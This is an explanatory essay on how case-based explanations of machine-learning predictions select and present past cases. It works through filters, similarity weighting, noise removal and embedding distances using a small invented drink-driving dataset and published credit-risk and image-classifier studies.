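# Case-based explanations of model predictions and how their cases are chosen and presented

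## What a case-based explanation is and why it needs retrieved cases

A case-based explanation accounts for a prediction by showing past cases whose outcomes are known. The prediction usually comes from a machine-learning model, and the cases usually come from its training data. People argued this way long before computers. A lawyer cites a precedent, and an estate agent justifies the price of a house by pointing to the one that sold next door.

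Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, introduce the idea with an example of two friends drinking in a bar. One tells the other that he is over the limit and should not drive home. To support this, she compares him to a driver whose conviction for drink driving was just in the newspapers. The comparison is somewhat convincing if the driver was the same sex and weight as her friend and had eaten and drunk the same. It is more convincing if the driver had drunk less, because the driver was then less likely than her friend to be over the limit, but still was.

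So the friend can choose whom to cite, and some choices are more convincing than others. Anyone who builds a program that explains predictions with cases faces the same choice among hundreds or millions of records, and needs a rule for making it.

### The terms, worked through on seven drinkers

This invented dataset is small enough to check by hand. The last column compares each person with a new person who drank 12 units of alcohol and weighs 70 kg.

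| Case | Units drunk | Weight (kg) | True label | Similarity to the new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 70 | over | 0.975 |
| B | 9 | 76 | over | 0.875 |
| C | 7 | 82 | under | 0.775 |
| D | 18 | 64 | over | 0.80 |
| E | 4 | 88 | under | 0.65 |
| F | 3 (a misprint for 13) | 58 | over | 0.675 |
| G | 5 | 85 | under | 0.70 |

A *case* is a recorded past input together with its known outcome. In this example, the input has two attributes, units and weight, and the outcome is the *true label*, over or under the limit. The *query* is the new input whose prediction needs explaining, here a person who drank 12 units and weighs 70 kg. Nobody has breathalysed this person, so the query has no true label yet. It has only a *model prediction*, the model's output for the query, which may be wrong.

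A *filter* is a yes-or-no condition that a case must meet to enter the *pool* (called the case base in older work). For example, Cummins and Bridge had real data of this kind on 136 drinkers in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005, and they dropped the nine with incomplete records, which left 127. *Selection* then uses a stated criterion to pick a few cases from the pool to show the reader. For now, all seven cases above are in the pool, including F with its misprint.

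Many selection criteria start from similarity. For a numeric attribute, Cummins and Bridge divide the difference between the two values by the attribute's range (the largest allowed value minus the smallest) and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the ranges are 20 units and 60 kg. Case B differs from the query by 3 units and 6 kg, so it scores 1 − 3/20 = 0.85 on units and 1 − 6/60 = 0.90 on weight. The average is 0.875 if both attributes count equally, but an analyst who thought units mattered more than weight could count them more heavily.

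The same numbers can also be used to make the prediction. *k-nearest-neighbour classification*, or k-NN, finds the k cases most similar to the query and predicts its class by a vote among them, with each vote weighted by the case's similarity. With k = 3, the nearest cases are A, B and D. All three were over the limit, so k-NN predicts "over" by 2.65 to 0.

If the weight stays at 70 kg and the drinking is lowered, this classifier still gives "over" at 7 units but gives "under" at 6. The *decision boundary*, the border between inputs the model puts in one class and inputs it puts in another, lies somewhere between those two values. A model's prediction can differ from the true label even for a recorded case. F's true label is "over", but the classifier returns "under" for F's recorded values, 3 units and 58 kg, because E and G outvote any third neighbour, including F itself.

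### Reasoning from cases, inventing examples, scoring attributes

Case-based explanation takes its name from case-based reasoning, a way of solving problems. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes a case-based reasoner as one that retrieves the most relevant cases from memory and adapts them to the new situation, instead of chaining general rules together. For example, a planner reworks an old plan, and a tax lawyer compares a client's home office with offices for which earlier clients got a deduction. The reasoner then stores the result as a new case. Explaining a prediction requires much less, because the prediction has already been made and the cases only have to account for it.

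The prediction itself need not come from cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a "twin-system" in which a neural network, used for its accuracy, predicts the price of a house from its size, location and number of rooms. To explain the prediction, a separate k-NN retriever finds similar houses with known prices in the same data, using an estimate taken from the network of how much each attribute matters. Such an explanation is *post hoc*, because a separate procedure produces it after the model makes its prediction. It is therefore an open question whether the explanation has *faithfulness*, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached the prediction. The question hardly arises when k-NN makes the prediction, since the neighbours given as the explanation also determine the prediction.

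A program can also invent examples. It could tell the 70 kg drinker that at 6 units the prediction would have been "under". That is true of the classifier, but nobody in the data weighed 70 kg and drank 6 units, so there is no breath test to compare it with. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, call examples "natural" only if they are taken directly from the training data. They prefer natural examples for two reasons. Such examples are plausible by definition, whereas generated images and other complex inputs often are not, and the reader doesn't have to trust a second model to understand the first. Implausibility is a minor concern with two numeric attributes but would be a serious one with a chest X-ray.

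Unlike a case-based explanation, feature attribution gives each attribute a score for its part in the prediction, for instance a large positive number for units drunk and a smaller negative one for weight. The reader gets no person to compare with the query. The two methods can work together, as in Keane and Kenny's twin system, where attribute weights help find the cases.

### The argument for retrieving cases

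The usual argument for showing recorded cases is roughly that a prediction by itself gives the reader no evidence that it is right, while a recorded case gives some because the reader can check it. By the same argument, people reason readily from examples but can take in only a few, so a system has to retrieve a few good ones from the many.

A prediction of "over" looks the same whether the model is right or wrong, and Leake argues that users who are to trust a conclusion may need convincing that it was reached in a reasonable way. A good track record, such as being right about 95 of the last 100 drinkers, is a decent reason to trust a model without seeing any cases, but it is an average, and the query may be one of the hard ones. Cummins and Bridge give an example in which two neighbours vote "over" with a similarity of 0.4 each and a third votes "under" with 0.75, so "over" wins by 0.8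 to 0.75. A reader who sees only the prediction cannot tell this vote from the 2.65 to 0 vote in the running example. Nor can a reader who also sees one supporting case, and Cummins and Bridge concede that an explanation that hides such a close vote is at least misleading.

Recorded cases have the advantage of being real. Case B's label came from B's breath, not from the model, so a sceptical reader could in principle check the record. But a real case may have nothing to do with the model's decision. Dodge (2022) conjectures in *Position* that explaining by cases is a bad idea unless the model is k-NN or something close to it, because only then did the cases shown play the part that the explanation implies, and for most other models the reader gets a false picture of how the model works. k-NN is also rare. Dodge puts it at 3.3% at most, based on a 2021 survey of the methods used on Kaggle,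 a data-science competition site.

In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) replies to Dodge by distinguishing between trust in the answer and trust in the system, either of which a reader may want. If people much like the one in the query were in fact over the limit, that supports the answer "over" however the model arrived at it. But the cases show how the system works only if the similarity measure is coupled to the factors the model uses, as in a twin-system. This seems right, though it only partly answers Dodge's objection. Cases from a retriever that ignores the model can still support the answer "over", but they can't support the claim that "the model predicted this *because of* case B", which is how many readers will interpret the explanation.

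A fair amount of evidence supports the claim that people reason readily from examples. Leake cites studies in which people drew on earlier cases while learning to program or use a text editor, making diagnoses as car mechanics or physicians, and making decisions under time pressure. Few user studies have adequately tested whether cases help people understand models; Keane and Kenny found fewer than five in a survey of 1,102 papers. Even when people reason readily from a case, they may not follow the model's reasoning. In an example from Poché and colleagues, the query and the retrieved case are both red and round, so the reader may conclude that the colour mattered when the model relied on the shape.

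An expert might guess correctly what makes two cases alike, and Keane and Kenny make the user's expertise one of the conditions for their twins to succeed. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake suggest that readers in an unfamiliar field may need explicit help with judging similarity. One way to help is to show the parts of the similarity score. In *myEACBR*, Lillehaug, Roth-Berghofer and Kofod-Petersen built a tool that does this for recorded dinners, where a total similarity of 75% breaks down into 100% for who ate the dinner and 50% for its price. For case A, the same display would show 0.95 for units and 1.00 for weight.

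Readers can take in only a few cases, which is the least controversial step in the argument. Cummins and Bridge watched an expert struggle to judge explanation cases with 14 attributes each, and some datasets have thousands of attributes. But an explanation with fewer cases is closer to an anecdote. Dodge calls the method a form of "proof-by-example", a known fallacy, and quotes an explanation for an unfavourable car-insurance decision. It opens with "thousands of similar cases" but then describes only one customer, which proves very little about anybody else. That customer, Claire, was 38, drove 850 miles a month and had an accident the following year.

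Leake answers that accidents are largely a matter of chance, so similar drivers do not reliably have similar records, and cases could not be expected to explain much about them. Cases should work better for explaining house prices, and presumably drunkenness too, since alcohol and body weight affect everyone in much the same way.

A developer could avoid the anecdote by reporting a count instead of a single person. Dodge quotes another explanation, from a system that predicts reoffending, in which the training data held ten people identical to Iliana, six of whom reoffended. A count is better evidence than a single case, but it can also refute the prediction it is meant to support. In earlier work by Dodge and colleagues, fewer than half of the people with identical features shared the predicted label for 16% of the test data. Dodge treats such self-refuting explanations as a defect of the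 method. One could equally say that the reader learns something useful about the prediction that a single well-chosen case would have concealed.

A case picked at random will not do. For example, Case E, who weighed 88 kg and drank 4 units, is no help to someone who weighs 70 kg and drank 12 units. But Leake says that picking by similarity works only if similar problems have similar outcomes, the recorded cases are of good quality, and there are enough of them to cover the inputs that come up. Dodge doubts that distance between inputs means much. The same step can change the prediction close to the decision boundary but never far from it. Attributes missing from the data make this worse. The seven invented records leave out each person's sex, last meal and hours of drinking, which the Dublin researchers recorded, so two people with a similarity of 1 could still give quite different breath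 readings.

A developer can show training cases only if the data still exist and the developer has permission to show them. Removing names may not be enough to make a case anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can identify a person.

Despite these objections, the argument supports retrieving cases as evidence about an answer in fields where similar inputs have similar outcomes. It gives much weaker support for using cases to explain the model.

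### Five goals, and different cases for each

The best case to show depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. In *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) list five goals: transparency, justification, relevance, conceptualisation and learning.

An explanation can provide transparency, by explaining how the system reached its answer, or justification, by explaining why the answer is a good one. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues illustrate both with CREEK, a system that recognises situations on a hospital ward by matching them to earlier ones. For transparency, CREEK displays what the new and old situations have in common, such as the same nurse and nearly the same time of day. For justification, the user can ask why 10:02 and 10:40 count as nearly the same, and CREEK shows that it rates them 95% similar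 given the spread of recorded times. Lillehaug and colleagues add that transparency is typically for experts and justification for non-experts.

For the 70 kg drinker, the two goals need different cases. A transparent explanation of the 3-NN prediction must show A, B and D, because those three voted. B alone is a better justification for "over", because B drank 3 units less than the query, weighed 6 kg more and was still over the limit. B is a *marginal case*, a case of the predicted class that lies between the query and the decision boundary, like the driver who had drunk less. A is more similar to the query but also drank more, so A's label is less surprising and less persuasive.

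Conceptualisation means clarifying the terms the system uses, and cases are of little use for this. In the Dublin data, "over the limit" meant a breathalyser reading of 36 or above, and stating that definition explains the term better than any number of cases would. Learning means understanding the field itself, which takes several cases. Cummins and Bridge point out that someone who sees a query under the limit, next to a lighter person who was also under but closer to the boundary, can learn that a lower weight makes being under the limit less likely.

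Relevance means showing why the system's question or strategy makes sense. If the drinker asks why anyone needs to know his weight, the natural answer is a pair of people who drank about the same amount, had very different weights and ended up on opposite sides of the limit. E and F appear to be such a pair only because of a misprint. E weighed 88 kg and was under the limit after 4 units, while F weighed 58 kg and was over it after a recorded 3 units. F actually drank 13 units, so the comparison doesn't show that weight made the difference.

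## Filtering the dataset before any case is selected

In the seven-drinker example, every record went into the pool, including record F, which has a misprint. Developers often apply one or more filters first, and a reader who sees only the final few cases cannot tell which filters they used.

A filter can leave thousands of cases or none, whereas a ranking puts the cases in order and a cutoff then takes the top few, however poor they are. For example, *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) uses influence methods to rank a model's entire training dataset for a single prediction, then evaluates selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples.

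A filter can also remove the case that would have ranked highest. In the close vote from the previous section, a filter that keeps only cases from the winning class removes the most similar of the three neighbours.

### Filters on the class

Many systems keep only cases whose class matches the prediction for the query. A case's class can mean either the model's prediction for it or its true label. The table shows four filters applied to the seven drinkers, for a query predicted "over". The model's prediction for a case is the 3-NN classifier's output for its recorded values.

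| Filter | Cases left in the pool |
|---|---|
| Model prediction is "over" | A, B, D |
| True label is "over" | A, B, D, F |
| Model prediction matches the true label | A, B, C, D, E, G |
| The same, but no case votes on itself | A, C, D, E, G |

The classifier misclassifies F, so filtering on predictions drops F and filtering on labels keeps it. Filtering on predictions makes sense for showing how the model treats similar inputs. Filtering on labels is better for evidence about who is actually drunk, because the labels came from a breathalyser. Cummins and Bridge filter on labels.

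After a class filter, the reader sees cases from only one class and so loses a sign of how certain the prediction is. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that many neighbours from the same class increase trust in a prediction, while a mixture of classes suggests that the prediction is uncertain.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how showing only cases from the predicted class affects users' decisions. Lay users saw a photo of a bird, the species an image classifier had predicted, and five training photos, and then accepted or rejected the prediction. When all five photos came from the predicted species, users accepted 90.99% of the right predictions but rejected only 22.28% of the wrong ones. Other users, who saw one photo from each of the classifier's five most probable species, accepted 79.78% of the right predictions and rejected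 49.31% of the wrong ones. So the filter seems to make people more trusting in general, which helps only when the model is right.

Keeping only the cases the model got right spares the reader confusing examples like F. It also hides the model's errors on inputs similar to the query, which are the errors the reader most needs to know about.

Whether the model gets a case right also depends on how the developer checks. B passes in the third row of the table because it is its own nearest neighbour and votes for its own label, so "over" wins by 1.85 to 0.90. If B is excluded, its nearest neighbours are C, A and G, and the classifier returns "under".

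Most models do somewhat better on their training data than on new data, so training cases tend to make a model look more accurate than it is. Held-out cases, which the developer kept back from training, give a fairer picture of its errors. But they had no effect on the model, so they can't show what it learned from.

Whichever the developer uses, the query itself should not be in the pool. Cummins and Bridge kept them separate by using 85 of their 127 drinkers as the pool and the other 42 as queries. They repeated this 100 times with different splits.

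### Incomplete and duplicate records

Dropping incomplete records makes similarity easier to compute, but a missing value can carry information. One example is a dataset that the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) released for a 2018 competition on explainable models. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes it as covering 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit lines, with 23 attributes each and three codes for missing values. The code −9 means that there is no credit-bureau record, −8 means that the record has no usable entries, and −7 means that the attribute doesn't apply, such as "months since most recent delinquency" for someone who has never made a late payment.

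*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed only the 588 rows in which every attribute was −9, which left 9,871. In the delinquency attribute, it replaced −7, the code for borrowers who had never been late, with 84 months. A stricter filter that dropped every row containing a code would remove all of these borrowers, who are presumably among the safest. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* merged all three codes into a single "missing" value, so a filter applied afterwards cannot separate borrowers who were never late from those whose history is unknown.

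The query can have missing values too. Cummins and Bridge ask whether a new drinker whose weight is unknown would be more convinced by cases that also lack a weight, by cases with any weight, or by cases whose weight makes the prediction less likely. They leave the question to further experiments.

Removing duplicates stops copies of one record from filling several of the few places in an explanation, but it also loses the number of matching cases. In Dodge's reoffending example, six of the ten people identical to Iliana reoffended. A duplicate filter would keep only one of the ten, who might or might not be one of the six.

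### A rule as a filter: the credit-risk tool

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a tool on the FICO data that handles every step from filtering the data to producing a finished table. Its model predicts whether an applicant will be at least 90 days late with a payment at some point in the first two years. The true label is "Bad" for applicants who were that late and "Good" for the rest. The model was right 73.8% of the time on held-out data.

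Chen and colleagues assume that somebody had already selected the applicants in the dataset for being at risk of default, using a rule that did not come with the data. About half of the applicants defaulted, so the dataset probably contains few ordinary, safe borrowers.

The tool first turns each attribute into yes-or-no features. For example, it splits the external risk estimate, a summary score from an outside source where higher means a safer borrower, at 64, 71, 76 and 81. Applicants with scores of 73 and 75 therefore count as alike on this attribute, but applicants with 63 and 64 do not.

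For each query, the tool then looks for a rule, which is a short list of conditions joined by "and". The rule has to meet two requirements:

- *Relevance*: the query satisfies every condition in the rule.
- *Global consistency*: no recorded case satisfies the rule but has a different model prediction from the query.

One applicant in the data, Observation 6, has a predicted high risk of default. The tool's rule for this applicant has two conditions: an external risk estimate of at most 63, and a revolving balance of at least 73% of the credit limit. In the data, 700 people (7.1%) satisfy both, and the model predicts a high risk for all 700. (The percentage fits a total of 9,871 and not 10,459, so Chen and colleagues probably dropped the same 588 empty rows.)

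Among the seven drinkers, "at least 8 units" is a rule of this kind for the 70 kg query. A, B and D satisfy it, and the classifier predicts "over" for all three. "At most 76 kg" is not such a rule, because F satisfies it but the classifier predicts "under" for F.

Global consistency covers only recorded cases. Rudin and Shaposhnik, who developed the method, describe global consistency as consistency with the model's predictions on past data (*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, 2023). For example, a new person who weighs 88 kg and drank 8 units would satisfy the drinking rule, but the classifier would return "under" because the nearest cases are C, E and G.

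To find the shortest rule, the program considers only conditions that the query satisfies. Each condition excludes some of the recorded cases with the opposite prediction. The program looks for the smallest set of conditions that together exclude all of those cases, which is a set-cover problem.

The shortest rule is easy to read but may fit very few people. The number of recorded cases that satisfy a rule is its *support*, and Chen and colleagues report how support trades off against length on the FICO data:

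| How the program chose the rule | Average number of conditions | Rules with support below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest conditions, ignoring support | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Fewest conditions, then highest support | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| One more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Longer rules fit more people because the program can loosen the other conditions when it adds one, although adding a condition to a fixed rule can only reduce its support. For example, one rule with three conditions allows a risk estimate of up to 71 instead of 63 and still fits 812 people. Its conditions on recent credit inquiries and past late payments exclude the people for whom the model predicts a low risk.

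The tool returns the shortest rule it can find with a support above 10, and lowers the threshold to 5 if there is none. If it still finds no rule, it reports that the applicant is an outlier. Chen and colleagues consider this message valuable because users then know to be more careful with the prediction. That seems right, since a plain similarity ranking would have shown five cases even for an outlier.

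*Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) takes it as clear that a large support helps users trust the explainer. It may, but the 700 are people who the model *predicted* would default. The rule does not include how many of them actually defaulted, so a model that was wrong about all of them would produce the same rule.

### Reading the table of five cases

The rule is the tool's filter. The tool then ranks the cases that satisfy it by how many yes-or-no features they share with the query, and shows the top five. This is the published example, without one attribute (months since the last credit inquiry) that is 0 in every row:

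| Case | Model prediction | True label | Average months in file | External risk estimate | Months since last delinquency | Months since newest account | Months since oldest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Bad | | 29 | 61 | 7 | 19 | 49 |
| 1049 | Bad | Bad | 29 | 61 | 7 | 19 | 49 |
| 1479 | Bad | Good | 36 | 61 | 11 | 9 | 150 |
| 1489 | Bad | Bad | 28 | 59 | 9 | 18 | 58 |
| 1134 | Bad | Bad | 26 | 56 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
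| 1171 | Bad | Bad | 38 | 63 | 15 | 4 | 110 |

The model predicts "Bad" for all five cases because the filter keeps only cases that satisfy a globally consistent rule, and any such case has the same prediction as the query. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right. The tool discloses in a line above the table that the cases share the prediction. Chen and colleagues intend the cases to let a user check the prediction by hand, but only the true labels can help with that.

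Four of the five true labels are "Bad". This is mild support at best, because about half of the applicants defaulted, so five people picked at random would include four or more defaulters about 19% of the time.

Case 1479 is probably the most useful row. The model gave this person the same risk estimate as the query and predicted "Bad", but the true label is "Good". A loan officer might notice that this person's oldest account was 150 months old, compared with 49 for the query, and conclude that the query is a worse risk. Case 1171 is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because that person's oldest account was 110 months old and the label is still "Bad". If the tool had kept only cases that the model got right, case 1479 would be missing and every label in the table would be "Bad", even though the model is wrong about one applicant in four.

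Case 1049 matches the query on every displayed attribute. Judging from the table, it seems likelier that the query came from the dataset and the tool retrieved the query's own record, though two different applicants could match on these attributes and differ on the rest. Chen and colleagues describe the queries as previously unseen. But in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, an earlier version of the work with the same table, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained the final model on the entire dataset, and Observation 6 also came from the dataset.

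If the inference is right, the "Bad" in that row is the query's own outcome, which a lender deciding on a new application could not know. Without that label, three of the remaining four are "Bad", and four randomly chosen applicants would have at least three "Bad" labels 31% of the time. A filter that excludes the query's own record would solve the problem.

### Noise removal

Noise removal is meant to get rid of errors like F's misprint. Cummins and Bridge describe a family of algorithms that delete a case if most of its neighbours have a different class. They consider running one before the system is used, because a stray case of the other class can mislead the search for a good explanation. They warn that the algorithm may delete correct but unusual cases.

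Both things happen with the seven drinkers. The table lists each case's three nearest neighbours, not counting the case itself.

| Case | True label | Three nearest neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | over | B (over), D (over), C (under) | keep |
| B | over | C (under), A (over), G (under) | delete |
| C | under | G (under), B (over), E (under) | keep |
| D | over | A (over), B (over), C or F (tied) | keep |
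| E | under | G (under), C (under), B (over) | keep |
| F | over | E (under), G (under), B or C (tied) | delete |
| G | under | E (under), C (under), B (over) | keep |

The algorithm correctly deletes F, but it also deletes B, a correct record that was the best justification for the prediction "over" in the previous section. It cannot tell them apart because both are "over" cases with mostly "under" neighbours. B has such neighbours because it lies near the decision boundary, and F because of a typing error. As Cummins and Bridge note, noisy cases are among the most marginal of their class, so a filter meant to remove noise will tend to delete correct marginal cases as well.

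If the classifier also uses the cleaned pool, its predictions change. For someone who weighs 70 kg, the decision boundary moves from between 6 and 7 units to 10 units. A 70 kg person who drank 9 units would now be classified as under the limit, even though B drank the same amount, weighed more and was over the limit.

Running the algorithm a second time is worse. Only A and D are left from the "over" class, so each has two "under" cases among its three nearest neighbours. The algorithm deletes both, which leaves no "over" cases in the pool. This happens partly because there are only seven cases, but a rare class in a large dataset could disappear in the same way.

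Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found a similar problem on real data. Training cases with a high loss, meaning cases that the model fits badly, kept appearing in explanations for many different queries, to which they were often irrelevant. On photos of dogs and fish, with five cases per explanation, the average similarity between query and cases was 0.52 for a standard method and 0.76 for an existing modification of it that suppresses high-loss cases.

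The same method did badly on another test. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages, such as that every message in French counts as spam, and checked that the model had learned them. They then measured what share of the cases shown for a relevant query either followed or broke the rule. The share was 0.8 for the standard method and 0.3 for the one that suppresses high-loss cases, because the cases that followed or broke the rule had a high loss. Nematov and colleagues conclude that removing outliers outright may not always be advisable.

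Noise removal is probably better used to flag cases for a person to check. Somebody who looked up the original records would find 13 units for F and correct it, and would leave B alone.

### Filtered evaluation sets

Researchers also filter the queries on which they test explanations, and this limits what their results can show. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues did this with court cases in *Rule of Thumb* (August 2026). A language model had predicted the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts, and law students had marked the passages responsible for the actual judgments. The researchers dropped every case that the model got wrong, along with cases whose text or markings were missing or unsuitable. This left 502 cases, of which they explained 101. Their method is a form of feature attribution that scores pieces of text, but the filter would affect a test of case-based explanations in the same way.

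On these cases, the method's scores agreed with the students' markings at 0.77, compared with 0.74 for SHAP, a popular alternative, and 0.47 for random scores. Rawal and colleagues note that these figures measure only agreement with law students, and that closer agreement does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

The filter was reasonable because the students had explained the court's decision, so their markings are a poor guide to why the model reached a different one. But with the wrong predictions removed, the result can't show what the explanations look like when the model is wrong, or whether a lawyer would notice the error. Rawal and colleagues say one purpose of explanations is to judge a model when there is no labelled data to test it on, and without labels nobody could remove the wrong predictions either.

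Cummins and Bridge used a similar filter when they asked 30 people which of two explanation cases was more convincing, including only queries with correct predictions. The answers show which cases persuade people of correct predictions, but the same kind of case would quite possibly persuade them equally well of incorrect ones.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, would have found almost no difference between two ways of choosing examples if they had left out the model's wrong predictions. Each method chose three examples from the predicted class, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong, and the 98 participants rated how correct each prediction was on a scale of 1 to 5. For correct predictions, the average ratings under the two methods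 were almost the same, 4.33 and 4.35. For wrong predictions they were 2.49 and 2.83, so the method with the lower average made errors easier to spot.

A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions is also filtered, because real models are usually right more than half the time. Nguyen and colleagues tested users on 300 right and 300 wrong predictions, although the bird classifier was right 88.59% of the time. On this balanced set, users who saw five different species judged 64.58% of the predictions correctly, compared with 54.55% for users who saw only the predicted species.

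The order would reverse at the classifier's real error rate. If users accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates as before, those who saw five species would be right about 76% of the time, and those who saw only the predicted species about 83%. These figures are rough, because users might behave differently if errors were rarer. A developer choosing between the two displays would also have to decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong prediction than to reject a right one.

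## Measuring similarity as the model sees it

Two inputs that look alike to a person can be far apart for the model. For example, someone comparing two drinkers might notice that they have the same build, while the model's prediction depends almost entirely on how much each of them drank. The similarity scores so far have weighted units of alcohol and body weight equally. That choice was arbitrary, and a different one would show the reader different cases.

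### Weights for the attributes

To count attributes unequally, an analyst multiplies each attribute's similarity by a weight (not to be confused with body weight), adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights:

similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the similarity on the first attribute, calculated as before, and w₁ is its weight. The table compares equal weights with weights of three for units and one for body weight. E and F rank below these five cases with either set of weights.

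| Case | True label | Similarity on units | Similarity on body weight | Total, equal weights | Total, three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.9625 |
| B | over | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.8625 |
| C | under | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.7625 |
| D | over | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| G | under | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.675 |

With equal weights, the three nearest cases are A, B and D, who were all over the limit. With three-to-one weights, C (0.7625) moves ahead of D (0.75), so the reader sees two people who were over and one who was under. A k-NN classifier with the new weights would still predict "over", by 1.825 to 0.7625. C overtakes D whenever units count more than twice as much as body weight.

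If k-NN makes the prediction, the explanation should use the classifier's own weights. For any other model, somebody has to find suitable weights. An expert could set them, but they would then reflect what the expert considers important, which may differ from what the model relies on.

A simple way to get weights from a model is to set one attribute to zero in every training case and measure how much the predictions change on average. This gives one set of weights for all queries, even though an attribute can matter a lot for some queries and not at all for others.

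### Weights for a single query

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculate separate weights for each query. They trained a neural network to predict blood alcohol from body weight, sex, meal, units drunk and time spent drinking. To explain a prediction, their system takes four steps:

1. It makes slightly altered copies of the query, changing one attribute at a time.
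2. It runs the network on each copy and records the prediction.
3. It fits a linear model to these predictions, in which copies closer to the query count for more. Each attribute's coefficient is then the rate at which the prediction changes with that attribute near the query.
4. It searches the real training data for the nearest neighbours, using the size of each coefficient as the attribute's weight.

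The invented copies serve only to measure the network, and the reader never sees them.

Suppose a network has learned that the breathalyser reading is 350 × units ÷ body weight. With the limit at 36, this gives the right answer for every drinker except F, whose record contains the misprint. The query's predicted reading is 60. One more unit would raise it by 5, and one more kilogram would lower it by about 0.86. Multiplying these effects by the ranges of 20 units and 60 kg gives 100 and 51, so units should count about 1.9 times as much as body weight. C overtakes D only at a factor of two, so D stays in the explanation, with a similarity of 0.768 to C's 0.767.

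For someone who weighs 70 kg and drank 6 units, the same network would give a ratio of about 3.9. For someone who drank nothing, body weight would have no effect at all. Nugent and Cunningham got this last result from their own network. For a 73 kg man who drank nothing, the only important attribute was the amount drunk, so it made no difference that the retrieved case weighed 69 kg. (That case may not be a real drinker, because they had added records with zero units to the training data.)

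The weights are only accurate near the query, and the nearest real case may not be very near. In another of their examples, the person in the query had been drinking for 200 minutes and the person in the retrieved case for 270. Blood alcohol first rises and then falls, so a rate measured at 200 minutes could be quite wrong at 270.

### Distances inside the network

Weighting attributes makes little sense for photos, where the attributes are single pixels. Instead, a program can measure distances between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent photos internally.

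Keane and Kenny describe an early system of this kind, which Caruana and colleagues built in 1999 to explain a network's predictions of death from pneumonia. The system recorded the activations of the network's hidden layer for the query and for every training patient. It then retrieved the patients whose activations were closest to the query's in straight-line distance. The trained network thus serves as the distance measure, and nobody has to choose weights. According to Keane and Kenny, the 1999 paper has no detailed results and no user trials.

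Each layer of a neural network produces a different embedding, so which cases count as similar depends on the layer the developer picks. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) retrieved neighbours from each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image classifier called ResNet18. For a photo of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with similar colours. Middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles more generally, some of which looked little like the car in the photo.

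An embedding can also contain information that hardly affects the prediction. Suppose a network's last embedding has only two numbers, and the score for the predicted class is 3 × the first number + 0.1 × the second.

| | Embedding | Distance from query | Contributions to the score | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (4, 1) | | (12, 0.1) | |
| Photo X | (4, 5) | 4 | (12, 0.5) | 0.4 |
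| Photo Y | (2, 1) | 2 | (6, 0.1) | 6 |

Photo Y's embedding is closer to the query's, but photo X gets its score in nearly the same way as the query does. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore compare contributions, which are activations multiplied by the weights that connect them to the predicted class. If more layers separate the embedding from the output, multiplication isn't enough, so they estimate the contributions with an existing attribution method. Of the three they tried, the best was DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the network.

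To compare methods, Kenny and Keane measured how often a k-NN classifier using each method gave the same prediction as the network on test data. These are the averages for seven datasets in table form, such as census and credit records, and for five tests on images:

| How k-NN measured similarity | Agreement on tables | Agreement on images |
|---|---|---|
| No weights (for images, raw activations) | 0.911 | 0.849 |
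| Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model | 0.933 | |
| Setting each attribute to zero | 0.944 | |
| Contributions from DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.996 |

Contributions did much better than the other methods, and the local linear model did no better than the cruder method that gives every query the same weights. But the scores near 1 partly result from the design. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network got wrong. When they left those cases in, agreement was lower, although the methods ranked the same. In addition, when a network has a separate output for each class, each case's contributions are calculated for the class predicted for that case. The embeddings of cases with different predictions are therefore multiplied by different weights, which would tend to separate the classes even if the embeddings were close together.

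High agreement also doesn't mean the cases are good explanations, as Kenny and Keane acknowledge. They do give one encouraging example, where the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest training images were all labelled 0 but looked like 6s, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026), a more recent and less encouraging example, also compares contributions but corrects for overlap. If two input features affect the same part of the embedding, a simple calculation can count their shared effect twice, and the correction is designed to reduce this. NObSP then measures the similarity of two inputs as the cosine of the angle between their lists of contributions, which depends on the proportions of the contributions but not on their overall size.

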